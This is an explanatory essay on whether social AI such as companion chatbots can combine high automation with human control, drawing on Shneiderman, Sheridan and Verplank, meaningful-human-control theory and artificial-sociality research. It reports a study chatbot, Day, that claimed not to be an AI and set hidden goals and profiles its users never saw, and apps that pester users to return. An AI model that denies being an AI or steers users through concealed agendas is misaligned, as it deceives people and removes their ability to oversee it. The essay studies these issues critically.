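# Automated social interaction and human control of AI systems

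## What is being automated, and what control over it would be

Chatbots, voice assistants, companion apps and social robots do some things that used to require another person. They greet people, recall what someone typed last week, make jokes, offer comfort and sometimes disagree. Researchers in human-computer interaction have long asked how much control people keep when a machine takes over a task. Social interaction is an unusual task to automate, because few people would want a friend who only followed orders. It is therefore unclear what it would mean to control a social machine, and whether one fully under its user's control would still seem social.

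OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September 2026, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap*. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant, have fewer users. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports that Replika, one of the best known, grew from 2 million users in early 2018 to more than 30 million by August 2024. But counting only companion app users leaves out people who turn to general-purpose chatbots for companionship. Manoli and colleagues surveyed 204 heavy users of ChatGPT and Replika and interviewed 30, and they found people confiding in ChatGPT about their feelings and using Replika as a writing assistant.

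### The appearance of social behaviour

*Artificial Sociality* (Natale and Depounti, 2024) gives the phenomenon its name and defines it as "technologies and practices that build an appearance of sociality in machines". Hofstede and colleagues had used the term in 2021 for computer models of human social behaviour. Natale and Depounti extend it to cover what developers do with such models. In their account, developers first gather knowledge of how people behave socially, nowadays by training neural networks on huge records of what people do online, and then build that knowledge into a system that communicates with users.

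The important word in the definition is "appearance". When a machine automates welding, it does what the welder did, and whether the weld holds doesn't depend on who is looking at it. According to Natale and Depounti, a chatbot that offers condolences is different because its makers have modelled only the part of social life that an observer can record. This leaves out empathy, in the sense of recognising and sharing another's feelings. Users may feel for the machine, but the relation is one-way, so the machine is social "only in the eye of the beholder". *Decoding Artificial Sociality* (Depounti and Natale, 2025) more bluntly describes an "illusion or artifice" that leads people to project social meanings onto the machine.

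Even someone who doubts that the illusion is complete can accept that developers can design and test only behaviour, and that the user supplies the rest. This complicates control. Turning down a heater makes the room colder for everyone in it, but whether making a chatbot less talkative makes it worse company depends on who is talking to it.

Artificial sociality overlaps with anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities to non-human things, but Natale and Depounti distinguish the two. A robot's face or movements can prompt anthropomorphism without any social behaviour. A chatbot can be good company while openly presenting itself as software, and some users like that it does. A chatbot also doesn't need social skill to appear social. Some programmers have made their chatbots behave antisocially because rudeness made them easier to mistake for a person.

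### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and their collaborators ran a long series of experiments on how people respond to computers. They concluded that people apply to computers the social rules they apply to one another, and do so without reflection, even while denying that a computer deserves such treatment. They called this conclusion "computers are social actors". *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) lists some of the effects: users returned a computer's politeness, brought gendered expectations to a machine that gave gender cues, and favoured a computer assigned to their team.

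The founding experiment, published in 1994, tested whether people are polite to computers. A desktop computer presented students with facts about American culture, tested them, and then praised its own teaching. Ten students rated the computer's performance on the machine they had just used, and ten rated it on an identical machine in another room. People usually judge someone's performance more kindly when that person asks them about it than when a third party does. The students did the same with the computer, rating it 5.6 on average when it collected the ratings itself and 4.5 when the machine in the other room did. The computer had no voice or face, and its text never used the word "I".

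Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the procedure with 132 participants and found ratings of 5.7 in both groups. Heyselaar's preferred explanation is novelty. The students of the early 1990s knew computers mainly as tools for e-mail and word processing, so a machine that praised itself was strange to them, and the effect may wear off for any technology once people are used to it. Heyselaar also mentions that people now assume all computers share data, so the participants may have been polite to both machines. The ratings fit this second explanation slightly better, since both new groups were as generous as the polite group of 1994, but a comparison across thirty years and two countries is weak evidence.

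The evidence on machines that talk is mixed. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) treats the core assumption as still valid, with possible limits for desktop computers, and names the machine's use of language as a key trigger. In *One size fits all?*, researchers applied to robots a test of how considerately people treat each other. Participants did not show robots the consideration they show humans, even after the researchers adapted the test. Kleinert, Heinrichs and Schiller (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that the AI's advantage held only when it was labelled as human. If social responses were as automatic as Reeves and Nass supposed, the label should have made no difference.

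The original claim survives only in a weaker form, which is enough for present purposes. People readily respond socially to a machine that uses language, even when they know it is a machine, but their responses may differ from those they would give a person. As *The User-In-Context Framework* notes, the old experiments also typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules and kept no record of the user. They therefore offer little guidance on a chatbot that has remembered someone for months.

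### The ten-level scale

The standard way of thinking about automation and control comes from research on remotely operated undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people operate these vehicles and their mechanical arms, and how the operator's role changes with the degree of automation. Their report is the source of a ten-level scale that engineers still use. A level on this scale is how much of an activity the machine decides and carries out without an instruction.

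*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (Shneiderman, 2020) reprints a version of the scale in which the computer gives no help at level 1 and the human does everything. The computer offers a complete set of options at level 2, a few at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts on its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the action. From level 7 upwards the computer acts by itself. It must report to the human afterwards at level 7, reports if the human asks at level 8, and reports only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

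Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her mother is ill. At level 5, the chatbot asks whether it should remember this and stores it only if she agrees. At level 7, it stores the fact and then notifies her. At level 10, it stores whatever its program selects without notifying her, and keeps the entry even if she tells it to forget.

Designers took the scale to mean that they had to pick a point on a line between human control and automation, where more of one meant less of the other. Shneiderman, a computer scientist who has long worked on interface design, calls the scale "mind-limiting" and concedes that his own textbook repeated it. The American standard for self-driving cars also follows a single line, with six levels from no automation to full autonomy. Sheridan himself remarked with some concern in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than anyone expected.

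Each step in the upper half of the scale takes something away from the human, first the need for their approval, then their veto, then their right to a report. Control falls as automation rises because the scale defines automation partly by these losses, so it cannot be evidence that they are unavoidable. Shneiderman accordingly puts automation and human control on separate axes.

The scale is also harder to apply to conversation than to undersea work. The operator of an undersea arm knows what the job is and can see whether the arm has picked up the right object. Someone chatting with Replika may have no such goal, and it is not at all clear which of Replika's decisions that person would want to approve.

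### The parts of conversational control

Control of a conversation is easier to understand when broken into parts. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026) gives examples of most of them. In the study, 22 adults chatted for about a month with Day, a companion chatbot the researchers had built on commercial language models. In a closing interview, participants saw the hidden instructions and notes that had guided the chatbot. The participants were mostly in their twenties and were recruited through personal contacts, so their experiences illustrate what can happen in such conversations but not how often it happens.

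Users have the most control over when an interaction starts and ends. Participants could leave Day whenever they wanted, and one annoyed participant ended a session after ten messages. A voice assistant such as Siri stays silent until someone speaks its wake phrase. However, Natale and Depounti describe encouraging scripts in Replika, inspired by cognitive behavioural therapy, that users can request but that the app may also send unprompted to seem spontaneous.

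The unrequested scripts are an example of initiative, which covers who opens a conversation, who changes its topic and who acts without being asked. Initiative can shift from one message to the next. One of Day's users, tired of its questions, responded with questions of her own, "so that he would work for me, not me for him".

A user can lose control over the topic while still doing most of the talking. Yun and colleagues gave Day two strategies, which they used in different weeks. Under one, Day pressed for depth on a single subject, and under the other, it was supposed to get "bored" and move on. During a serious conversation about a participant's relationship, Day wrote that heavy subjects bored it and asked about the oddities of life in South Dakota. Another participant complained that it had "railroaded the conversation".

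Companion apps most visibly give users control over the companion's personality. Replika's users choose a name, an avatar and a type of relationship, such as friend or romantic partner, and they can create several characters. Day's users had no such settings. The researchers had instructed Day to present itself as human, and when one participant asked how an AI could have eaten pizza, it replied that it was not an AI. Another participant insisted that an AI should never pretend to be a real person, but could not change Day's behavior and could only trust it less.

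Memory includes what the machine stores about a user and whether the user can see, change or delete it. Before each session with Day, a second language model read the entire chat history, wrote a profile of the participant, selected memories and set goals for the coming conversation. Participants saw none of this until the interview. Day was therefore near the top of Sheridan and Verplank's scale for memory but at the bottom for ending a session, a difference that a single level for the whole system would have hidden.

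The remaining part is correction, the power to make the machine behave differently and have the change last. Within a conversation, Day was fairly easy to correct. When one man asked it to be more critical, it began to criticise him. After seeing the strategies, 12 of the 22 participants wished they could set lasting rules, for instance that Day should "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired".

A user can have some of these parts of control without the others. Someone who has chosen every feature of a Replika avatar may have little say over what it brings up in conversation. A Siri user, by contrast, decides when it speaks, but writers at Apple have scripted many of its jokes.

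### Whose control, and whether it is real

So far "control" has meant user control: the user's power to start, steer, limit, correct and end what a system does. The company that runs the system has provider control, which is power over the system's behaviour, memory and availability. In August 2025 OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, a model to which many people had grown attached. Manoli and colleagues recount that, after widespread complaints, OpenAI restored the model for a time and worked on making its successor, GPT-5, "warmer and friendlier". Users influenced the company but could not bring the model back themselves. Yun and colleagues had provider control in their own study. They switched Day's strategy on fixed dates, and 18 of the 22 participants went through at least one switch without knowing that anyone had made it.

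This makes "human control" ambiguous. If a chatbot's makers can rewrite its character overnight, they have very firm control over it, but its users may have hardly any. Natale and Depounti are asking about the users' control.

A user's sense of control can also differ from the control they actually have. One of Day's participants said of some conversations, "I felt like I controlled the conversation", and she enjoyed it. But a second model was writing goals for those conversations that she could not see. She may have been right, since Day often did follow its users' lead, but she had no way to know. Conversely, a person may feel pushed around by a chatbot that he could switch off at any moment. Studies that rely on participants' reports, as this one largely does, measure the sense of control. Establishing how much control users actually have requires examining the system's instructions and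 settings.

Personal autonomy is a third concept, a person's capacity to act on values and reasons that are their own. Yun and colleagues are right to distinguish it from the agency they study and leave it aside, because more control does not always bring more autonomy. A man who has resolved to drink less might ask a chatbot to nag him every evening until Sunday, whatever he says in the meantime. He gives up some control over the chatbot for the sake of something he values. Another man might control every setting and use them to build a companion that agrees with everything he says, until he no longer thinks anything through without its approval. He has user control and feels in control, but it is doubtful whether his opinions are still his own.

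Natale and Depounti ask whether the automation of sociality can go together with a high level of human control, and they treat this as a question of interface design. Shneiderman wants users to be in command of highly automated systems, whereas artificial sociality encourages users to treat the system as a partner with its own personality, partly by having it act in ways they did not direct. Natale and Depounti argue that users of such systems do not have full control, and they write that their question "remains to be answered".

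## The view that good design can give both

In a 2020 paper and in the book *Human-Centered AI* (2022), Shneiderman argues that good enough design can raise automation and human control together, and that for complex tasks designers should raise both. His examples are mostly familiar devices such as elevators, cameras and thermostats. None of the paper's worked examples is a machine that converses, so applying the argument to a companion chatbot requires some extrapolation.

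### Two axes and four quadrants

Shneiderman's chart puts the level of automation on the horizontal axis and human control on the vertical. Clocks, mousetraps and land mines are at the lower left, with little of either. Airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers are at the lower right. They have to act faster than a person could decide, so their makers give up human control during use and rely on careful design and testing beforehand. Activities that people want to do themselves, such as cycling, baking and playing the piano, are at the upper left. Devices like the digital camera are at the upper right. The camera sets the focus and aperture and compensates for shaky hands, while the photographer frames the picture, previews it on the screen, and can touch the face that should be in focus.

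Shneiderman considers the upper right the goal "often, but not always", and wants it for complex and poorly understood tasks that people carry out in varying circumstances. Once the circumstances become standard, as in an elevator shaft, the computer can take over more. A companion chatbot belongs in the upper right by that criterion, because few tasks are less standard than talking to someone about her sick mother.

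Designers can go too far along either axis. Shneiderman's main example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *AI Designed With Humans in Mind*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that software meant to prevent stalls kept pushing the nose down because of a faulty sensor, and the pilots did not know how to override it. According to Shneiderman, the designers believed the system could not fail, so the manual did not mention it. Human control is excessive when it lets people make deadly mistakes, such as starting a car while drunk or taking a train too fast round a curve. Engineers prevent these with ignition locks that test the driver's breath and systems that limit the train's speed. Shneiderman considers it good design that a self-cleaning oven will not open above 600°F. High control on his chart therefore means control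 within limits that someone else has set.

His rules for reaching the upper right, which he calls the Prometheus Principles, are mostly about keeping people informed. Relevant objects and actions should stay visible. Users should be able to work in quick, small, reversible steps, and the system should acknowledge each step, show its progress and report when it has finished. In *Book Review*, the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's reviewer highlights two other themes from the 2022 book: control centers, from which people supervise many automated systems at once, and audit trails, records that let people work out afterwards how an error came about.

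The elevator shows how the principles work in practice. A passenger presses a button, which lights up, a display shows where the car is, and a tone sounds when it arrives. Inside, she presses another button, which also lights up, and watches the floors go by. Meanwhile, an algorithm coordinates several cars according to the time of day and the load, the doors open only at a floor, and triply redundant safety systems keep the car from falling. Firefighters can override the normal operation. The passenger decides almost nothing except where to go, which is all she wanted to decide. Control in Shneiderman's sense is mainly control over the outcome, along with enough information to tell whether it is coming. This is a reasonable definition of control, and it suits elevators especially well because a passenger can tell the machine everything she wants by pressing a button.

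### Four pumps and four check-ins

A companion is more like the pump that lets patients give themselves pain relief after surgery or during a severe illness, because only the patient can tell whether the relief is working. Shneiderman describes four designs for it. The simplest is a drip that delivers a fixed amount of morphine, with little automation and little control for the patient. A more automated pump varies the dose by time of day, activity and readings from body sensors. The patient still has hardly any control, and the sensors cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.

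In the third design, the patient squeezes a trigger to release a dose. A lock then prevents another dose for six to ten minutes and limits the total over one to four hours. The fourth design keeps the trigger but uses sensors and machine learning to choose a dose that suits the patient and the disease. It also explains why limits matter, and staff in a hospital control center monitor hundreds of pumps and review their records.

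Shneiderman places the third and fourth pumps in the same upper half of the chart, which is debatable. With the third, the patient largely decides how much morphine to take. With the fourth, the patient asks for relief and the machine sets the amount, so the patient has as much control over the pain but less over the dose. For a pump, the pain is surely what matters, because nobody cares about the dose for its own sake. But the example shows that one cannot place a design on the vertical axis without first knowing what the person wants.

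The same four designs are possible for a companion chatbot's daily check-in message. Suppose the user is the woman whose mother is ill. In the simplest design, the app sends everyone "How was your day?" at eight in the evening, and she cannot change the wording or the time. In the highly automated design with little control, a language model reads her past messages and decides when to write and what about. On Tuesday it asks about the hospital while she is in a meeting. She cannot find out why it picked that moment, and all she can do is switch off notifications.

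With high control and little automation, she writes the message herself, "Ring the ward, then eat something," and chooses when the app delivers it. She gets exactly what she asked for, but it is hardly company, since only she has thought about her evening.

In the fourth design, she sets limits and the model works within them. She allows one message a day, between six and nine, with questions about her mother but not about work. The model picks the time and writes the text. A screen shows what the app has stored about her mother and whether a message is due tonight. Each message comes with a short reason, such as "you said the operation was today". She can silence the chatbot for the evening or drop a subject for good with one tap. The app confirms the change, and a second tap reverses it. As with the morphine, there are also safeguards she did not choose. For instance, the app might stop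 writing after three unanswered messages, and someone at the company might review complaints.

This fourth check-in combines high automation with a good deal of control, and a company could build it with existing technology. But it follows the Prometheus Principles less closely than the camera does. A photographer sees the picture before taking it, but if the woman had to approve each message in advance, she would already have read it. She is also limited in what she can reverse. She can delete what the app has stored, but she cannot unread a question that reaches her in the corridor outside intensive care. She controls the app mostly by setting limits beforehand and making corrections afterwards. She has very little control over the individual messages, which are what make the chatbot seem like company.

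The one social activity on Shneiderman's chart, playing with children, is not at the upper right. He lists it with cycling and playing the piano as something people do for its own sake. Computers may help with training or guidance, but automating the activity itself would defeat its purpose. If confiding in a friend is like playing with a child, the fourth check-in may be a good design for something nobody should automate.

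The comparison is limited. A father who gets a robot to play with his daughter has automated his own part in the game, whereas the woman still does her half of the talking and the company has automated the friend's half. Shneiderman's chart ranks how much of a person's task the machine performs, and it has no obvious place for an activity that needs two people. He has little reason to add one, since he objects to machines that invite emotional bonds.

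### Control through reasons

A second argument for combining automation with control comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. According to *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025), the campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report, and it still has no universally accepted definition. Much of the later philosophical work builds on *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018), which points out that a person's presence is not enough for control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the process without really controlling it. But people can control a distant, unattended machine if it stands in the right relation to their reasons.

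Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define that relation by adapting a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone acting from a phobia fails the first requirement, and someone who has been brainwashed fails the second. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, and derive two conditions, tracking and tracing.

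Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A system that gets the right result meets this requirement only if it would have behaved differently had the reasons or the facts been different. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge. A system M tracks a fact P when M would indicate P if P were true and would not indicate P if P were false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate failure with a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It sorted the pictures successfully by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

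Tracing requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. If programmers know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, then no one meets both conditions and the weapon is not under meaningful human control.

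Neither condition limits how much can be automated. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say explicitly that high autonomy can and should go with human control, which is close to Shneiderman's conclusion. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes how their theory departs from engineering tradition. Engineers have usually looked at how much the controller causally operates the system, whereas in this theory, control depends on how well the system's behaviour aligns with the controller's reasons and goals.

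A chatbot that messages users first is a harder test of both arguments than an elevator. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, Xu (2026) contrasts older automated machines, which wait for someone to activate them, with AI systems that can act unprompted on cues such as a user's behaviour or emotions. Xu's examples of the older kind include elevators and washing machines, which are also among Shneiderman's examples of successful design.

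Suppose the app writes to the woman on an evening when she is lonely and glad to hear from it, but the model writes to anyone who has been quiet for two days, because quiet users tend to come back when prompted. The message looks considerate, but the model is responding to her silence and not her loneliness, so her silence has the same role as the snow in the earlier example. She would get the same message if she were quiet because she had fallen asleep at her mother's bedside. To meet the tracking condition, the chatbot would have to respond to that difference, or at least to what she has told it. How responsive it must be depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect a service robot in healthcare to be more responsive to a user's distress than one in a shop, and a companion that invites confidences seems closer to the healthcare robot.

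Even a very responsive chatbot will meet situations that the user's reasons do not settle. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that the theory has neglected such cases. For example, if the user's mother had an operation this morning, there are reasons to ask how it went and reasons to leave the user in peace, and a good friend might do either. The chatbot will do one of them, and none of her reasons explains which. A self-driving car that picks one of two equally good routes raises the same difficulty, but the choice rarely matters to the passenger. A chatbot with initiative constantly makes such choices about topics, jokes and reassurance, so the tracking condition may be unable to assess much of what it does. The fourth check-in avoids some of this by asking her beforehand, which turns an open choice into an instruction, though this works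 better for times and topics than for jokes, where it does not work very well.

Tracing is easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy. It is enough that someone at the company knows how the model tends to misjudge people in distress and accepts responsibility for the consequences. The woman need not understand or decide anything. The researchers who built Day, for instance, could trace its changes of subject to their own hidden instructions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that the relevant reasons may be those of designers or legislators, and that a system can be under meaningful human control while it serves bad ends.

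A companion app that pesters people to return because its maker wants them to could therefore count as being under meaningful human control, depending on whose reasons are considered relevant. Natale and Depounti ask about users, so meaningful human control answers their question only if we add that the user's reasons come first.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, propose four properties that designers can aim for, which would give users some protection. One is an explicit account of the situations in which the system ought to operate, on moral as well as technical grounds. Liu and Xu similarly want human involvement to increase with risk, and they would let AI handle basic customer support alone. The makers of an AI companion could rule out unprompted check-ins after a death in the family, even though a check-in might look as harmless as customer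 support.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also require that nobody bear more responsibility than their ability and authority to control the system warrant. By that standard, a company could not blame the woman for an ill-timed message because she had left a setting on, if she could not have foreseen what the model would write. The other two properties are that people and AI systems represent the situation in compatible ways, and that explicit links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible.

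### The trouble with supervising

Both arguments depend on people being able to use the control that designers give them. Research on automated plants and aircraft gives some reason to doubt that they can. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how, when engineers automate whatever they can, operators are left mostly to watch and to take over when something goes wrong. But manual skills deteriorate without practice, so a formerly experienced operator may handle an emergency like a beginner, at a time when the plant needs unusual actions. Operators also lose their feel for what the process is doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in up to half an hour early to get that feel before taking over.

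People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cites evidence that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Bainbridge adds that if a computer is used because it makes better decisions than a person, the person who has to check those decisions faces "an impossible task".

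Mica Endsley, another human-factors researcher, argues that as a system becomes more autonomous and more reliable, its supervisors become less aware of the situation and less likely to be able to take over. *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) calls this the automation conundrum. Endsley's *Situation awareness and the future of automation* attributes the loss of awareness partly to poor vigilance and misplaced trust. Operators also receive different feedback from an automated system, and they process information more passively when they are not doing the work.

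A 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, mostly with students as operators, measured the trade-off. The researchers ranked the designs in each experiment from least to most automated and correlated the ranks with the results, on a scale from −1 to +1. More automation went with better performance while the automation worked (+0.51), but with worse performance when it broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). It also went with lower awareness of the situation (−0.29). In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, most of whom had worked on the analysis, call this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

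The trade-off looked much steeper in six experiments that compared machines that only analyse information with machines that also select an action. The correlations were +0.68 in normal operation and −0.90 after a breakdown. The second figure appears to rest on only two of the six experiments, so its direction is more reliable than its size. The researchers recommended that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where recovery from failure is a serious concern. For the check-in, the chatbot would propose a message, such as "Shall I ask tomorrow how the operation went?", and wait for her answer. She might appreciate the question once or twice, but after a few weeks she would probably agree to everything without reading it, much like the operator with the log.

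### How the defenders reply

Some researchers doubt that the trade-off exists outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested it with expert operators in a full-scale nuclear control-room simulator and did not find it. Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. A valve in the plant failed while the automated assistant kept working, and a working assistant would be expected to help with a broken valve. The experiment also had no measure of routine performance and only eight crews in each condition, and the operators' own ratings did point to a trade-off. These are good objections, but evidence from complex settings is still missing. Wickens and colleagues concede that the original analysis lacked studies of real operators in such settings, and they call its application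 there an open issue.

Evidence from driving is also mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies find an unsuitable level of mental workload in partly automated cars, while others find about the same workload as in manual driving.

Shneiderman replies differently, by arguing that the critics support his view. He cites both Bainbridge and Endsley as critics of autonomy, and the operators they describe do resemble people whom designers have pushed towards the lower right of his chart. By contrast, an elevator passenger never has to watch the hoist, and composing the picture keeps a photographer's attention on it. On this view, designers should keep people active, and the poor record of passive supervision is not evidence against designs that avoid it. This is partly persuasive, but Shneiderman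 himself lists the loss of skill and the difficulty of staying vigilant among the questions that are still hard.

Better displays might help. Slides from a NASA talk on automation state that highly automated systems cause greater problems when they fail, and that transparency can mitigate these problems by helping people stay aware of the situation. The 2014 researchers expected clearer displays to soften the trade-off but found no sign of this in their 18 experiments. They warned that they had too few studies to draw a conclusion. The claim that good design can remove the trade-off is therefore plausible but has less support than the trade-off itself.

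None of those experiments involved companionship, and some of the difficulties apply to it more than others. The woman with the check-in reads every message and is the best judge of whether it was welcome, so she does not face Bainbridge's impossible task of watching for a rare fault. But the app may store a wrong diagnosis for her mother, or an update may change when it sends messages, and she would have to open the memory screen to find out. If the app has behaved well for six months, she has probably stopped looking. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously", but a language model writes as fluently about the wrong illness as about the right one.

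Shneiderman's control center would have professionals monitor the system instead of the user. This is an obvious gain in a hospital, where patients expect nurses to monitor their morphine. With a companion chatbot, company staff would review private conversations, or statistics drawn from them, and decide when to step in. The whole system might then be safer and more fully under human control, but the provider would hold the extra control.

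### Measuring the two axes

Shneiderman ends his 2020 paper by calling for objective measures of control and autonomy, tied to particular tasks. Without them, placing a design on his chart is a matter of judgement, as the third and fourth pumps show. Even automation, the horizontal axis, is hard to measure. The 2014 meta-analysis used ranks because the researchers could not measure how much more automated one design was than another. They also doubted whether anyone could put different kinds of automation on a common scale.

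Later proposals have not closed the gap. *Evaluating Front-end & Back-end of Human Automation Interaction Applications* (2024) criticises an earlier set of metrics for listing the level of automation without explaining how to quantify it, and aims to supply its own benchmark. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* treats tracking as a matter of degree, which at least gives researchers something to measure. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues mention frameworks that quantify factors affecting meaningful human control in automated vehicles, but their own four properties are qualitative.

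Control is easier to measure in cars, because researchers can compare what the driver intended with where the car went. A rough equivalent for the check-in would be fairly easy to devise. A tester could tell the chatbot to stop mentioning her mother and count how often the subject comes up in the next hundred messages, then do the same with instructions about timing and tone. Comparing the counts with users' estimates would show how far their sense of control differs from their actual control. This would test only whether users can correct the chatbot. Control over its unprompted messages would be harder to measure, because the tester would first have to find out which of them the user would have wanted.

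## The view that a machine seems social only by escaping control

The design of the daily check-in gave the woman little control over individual messages, and those messages made the app seem like company. Natale and Depounti suspect that these two facts are connected. They accept Shneiderman's aim but doubt that designers can achieve it when they automate social interaction, because a machine comes to seem social partly by doing things its user did not direct.

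### What Replika's users do not decide

Natale and Depounti accept that someone who opens Replika for comfort or entertainment is using it as a tool, and to that extent remains in charge. But they argue that Replika produces the comfort by withholding control. Their main example is the supportive, therapy-style scripts that the app sometimes sends without being asked. The wording may be the same as when the user requests a script, but people usually value a kind word less when they had to ask for it.

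Replika's avatars also bring up new topics or answer in odd and apparently unpredictable ways. According to Natale and Depounti, this is meant to make them seem more human, since many people regard unpredictability as characteristic of human intelligence. The user's emotional reward comes from behaviour she doesn't control, because it leads her to see the avatar as having a personality of its own.

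Users want a social machine to escape their control, up to a point. Depounti, Saukko and Natale (2022), in *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, studied a Reddit forum of about 30,000 members, apparently mostly men, who discussed using Replika as a girlfriend. They analysed 110 of the most voted-on posts from the first five months of 2021, along with the comments. Members expected to customise the bot to serve their needs, but also expected it to have a mind of its own, preferably a witty one. They were impressed when a bot used words that nobody had taught it. Depounti and colleagues see old fantasies about women in these expectations, as well as fantasies about machines, since the ideal girlfriend bot obeyed her training while seeming independent.

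A similar pair of wishes appears outside the forum about bot girlfriends, whose members are probably not typical of users in general. The ChatGPT and Replika users whom Manoli and colleagues studied liked both a chatbot's emotional resonance and its constant availability and endless tolerance, which no independent friend could offer.

Natale and Depounti think voice assistants fit Shneiderman's aim better, because people use them for practical tasks and have to call them first. But they also see the same mechanism as in Replika in the assistants' scripted jokes, which writers make ironic so that they sound improvised. The resemblance is only partial, because someone who asks a voice assistant a silly question has decided to hear a joke and just can't predict which one, much as an elevator passenger doesn't choose which car comes. Users of voice assistants seem to give up very little control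 in exchange for a little sociality.

### Virtual contingency

Natale and Depounti describe Replika as an example of "virtual contingency", which they explain as programming machines to behave unpredictably but in a controlled way. They borrow the term from the sociologist Elena Esposito, whose own account is more specific.

In *Artificial Communication*, Esposito (2022) argues that algorithms have become partners in communication without becoming intelligent. She follows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication takes place when someone understands that someone else has said something, regardless of what that person had in mind. On this definition, a watch gives us information but is not a partner, because its maker settled in advance how it would tell the time. But a digital assistant's answer did not exist before the question, and not even the programmers decided what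 it would be, so the user can attribute it only to the machine.

Contingency, in Esposito's sense, means that a choice among several options could have been different. An algorithm that follows its instructions has no contingency of its own. Nobody minds this in older machines, and she cites Heinz von Foerster's observation that when such a machine becomes unpredictable, we think it is broken, not original. But people want newer algorithms to give them something they did not already know. Designers therefore have to program results that nobody has predicted while keeping control of the machine, a goal Esposito calls "a controlled lack of control". Her example is Cozmo, a toy robot programmed to be unpredictable without being random. It is fun only if its behaviour seems a fitting response to the person playing with it.

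A child playing with a doll supplies the doll's surprises herself, but a learning algorithm gets its surprises from other people. Google's ranking of web pages, for example, relied on the links that people had made between pages and ignored what the pages said. Esposito defines virtual contingency as this ability of algorithms to use the contingency of users to act as competent partners. In *Artificial Communication?*, Esposito (2017) called an earlier version of the idea "virtual double contingency". A language model is a very good example of virtual contingency, because what it writes derives from what a great many people have written, while a stock script that Replika sends at an unexpected moment is a poor one, since it borrows nothing from other users.

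In both versions the makers decide how far the machine may stray from what the user asked for and which subjects it must avoid. Members of the Reddit forum ran into these limits when their bots would not discuss vaccines or religion, and when the app replaced explicit language with silly substitutes. The makers do not choose each result. Esposito writes that Google's programmers designed only the algorithm's ability to modify itself, and she regards controlling such opaque processes as the real challenge. But the makers choose the range within which the results fall and can narrow it, so when Replika seems to be out of control, it is only out of the user's control.

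### The argument in steps

Natale and Depounti offer examples and a worry, not a formal proof. One way to set out the reasoning behind the worry is this:

1. A machine seems social only if some of its conduct seems to be its own.
2. Conduct seems to be the machine's own only if the user did not determine it.
3. To have high control over a machine is to determine its conduct.
4. Therefore, a machine under its user's high control does not seem social.

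The argument needs two changes to be valid. Premise 1 requires only that some of the machine's conduct seem to be its own. If a user with high control determined most of that conduct, the rest might still make the machine seem social, so premise 3 has to refer to all of it. Premise 2 also mixes how things seem with how they are. Whether a remark seems to come from the machine depends on whether the user thinks she determined it, and she won't think so if it results from a setting she changed and has since forgotten. The argument is therefore mainly about the sense of control, and it applies to actual control only where users are aware of having it.

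Premise 1 is fairly plausible. It seems to hold even for a child's doll, because the child, who does all the talking, pretends that the doll has wishes of its own.

Premise 2 is more doubtful, because people also recognise agents by how they respond. Beier and Carey (2013), who study how infants tell agents from objects, mention earlier work suggesting that infants use a thing's reactions to their behaviour as a cue. Psychologists call such reactions "contingent" because they depend on what the infant does, which is nearly the opposite of what Esposito means by the word. A machine that did not respond to its user at all would be outside her control, but it would not provide company. Premise 2 must therefore allow the user to prompt the machine's behaviour, as long as she does not determine what it does.

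### Alarm clocks, robots and marbles

The best evidence for premise 2 comes from psychology experiments that predate today's companion chatbots. In *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people watch marbles that moved as if alive. Participants who could not control the marbles described them as agents with intentions more than participants who could. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010) point out in *Making Sense by Making Sentient* that the only measure was the language of the participants' descriptions, so people without control may have had more to say.

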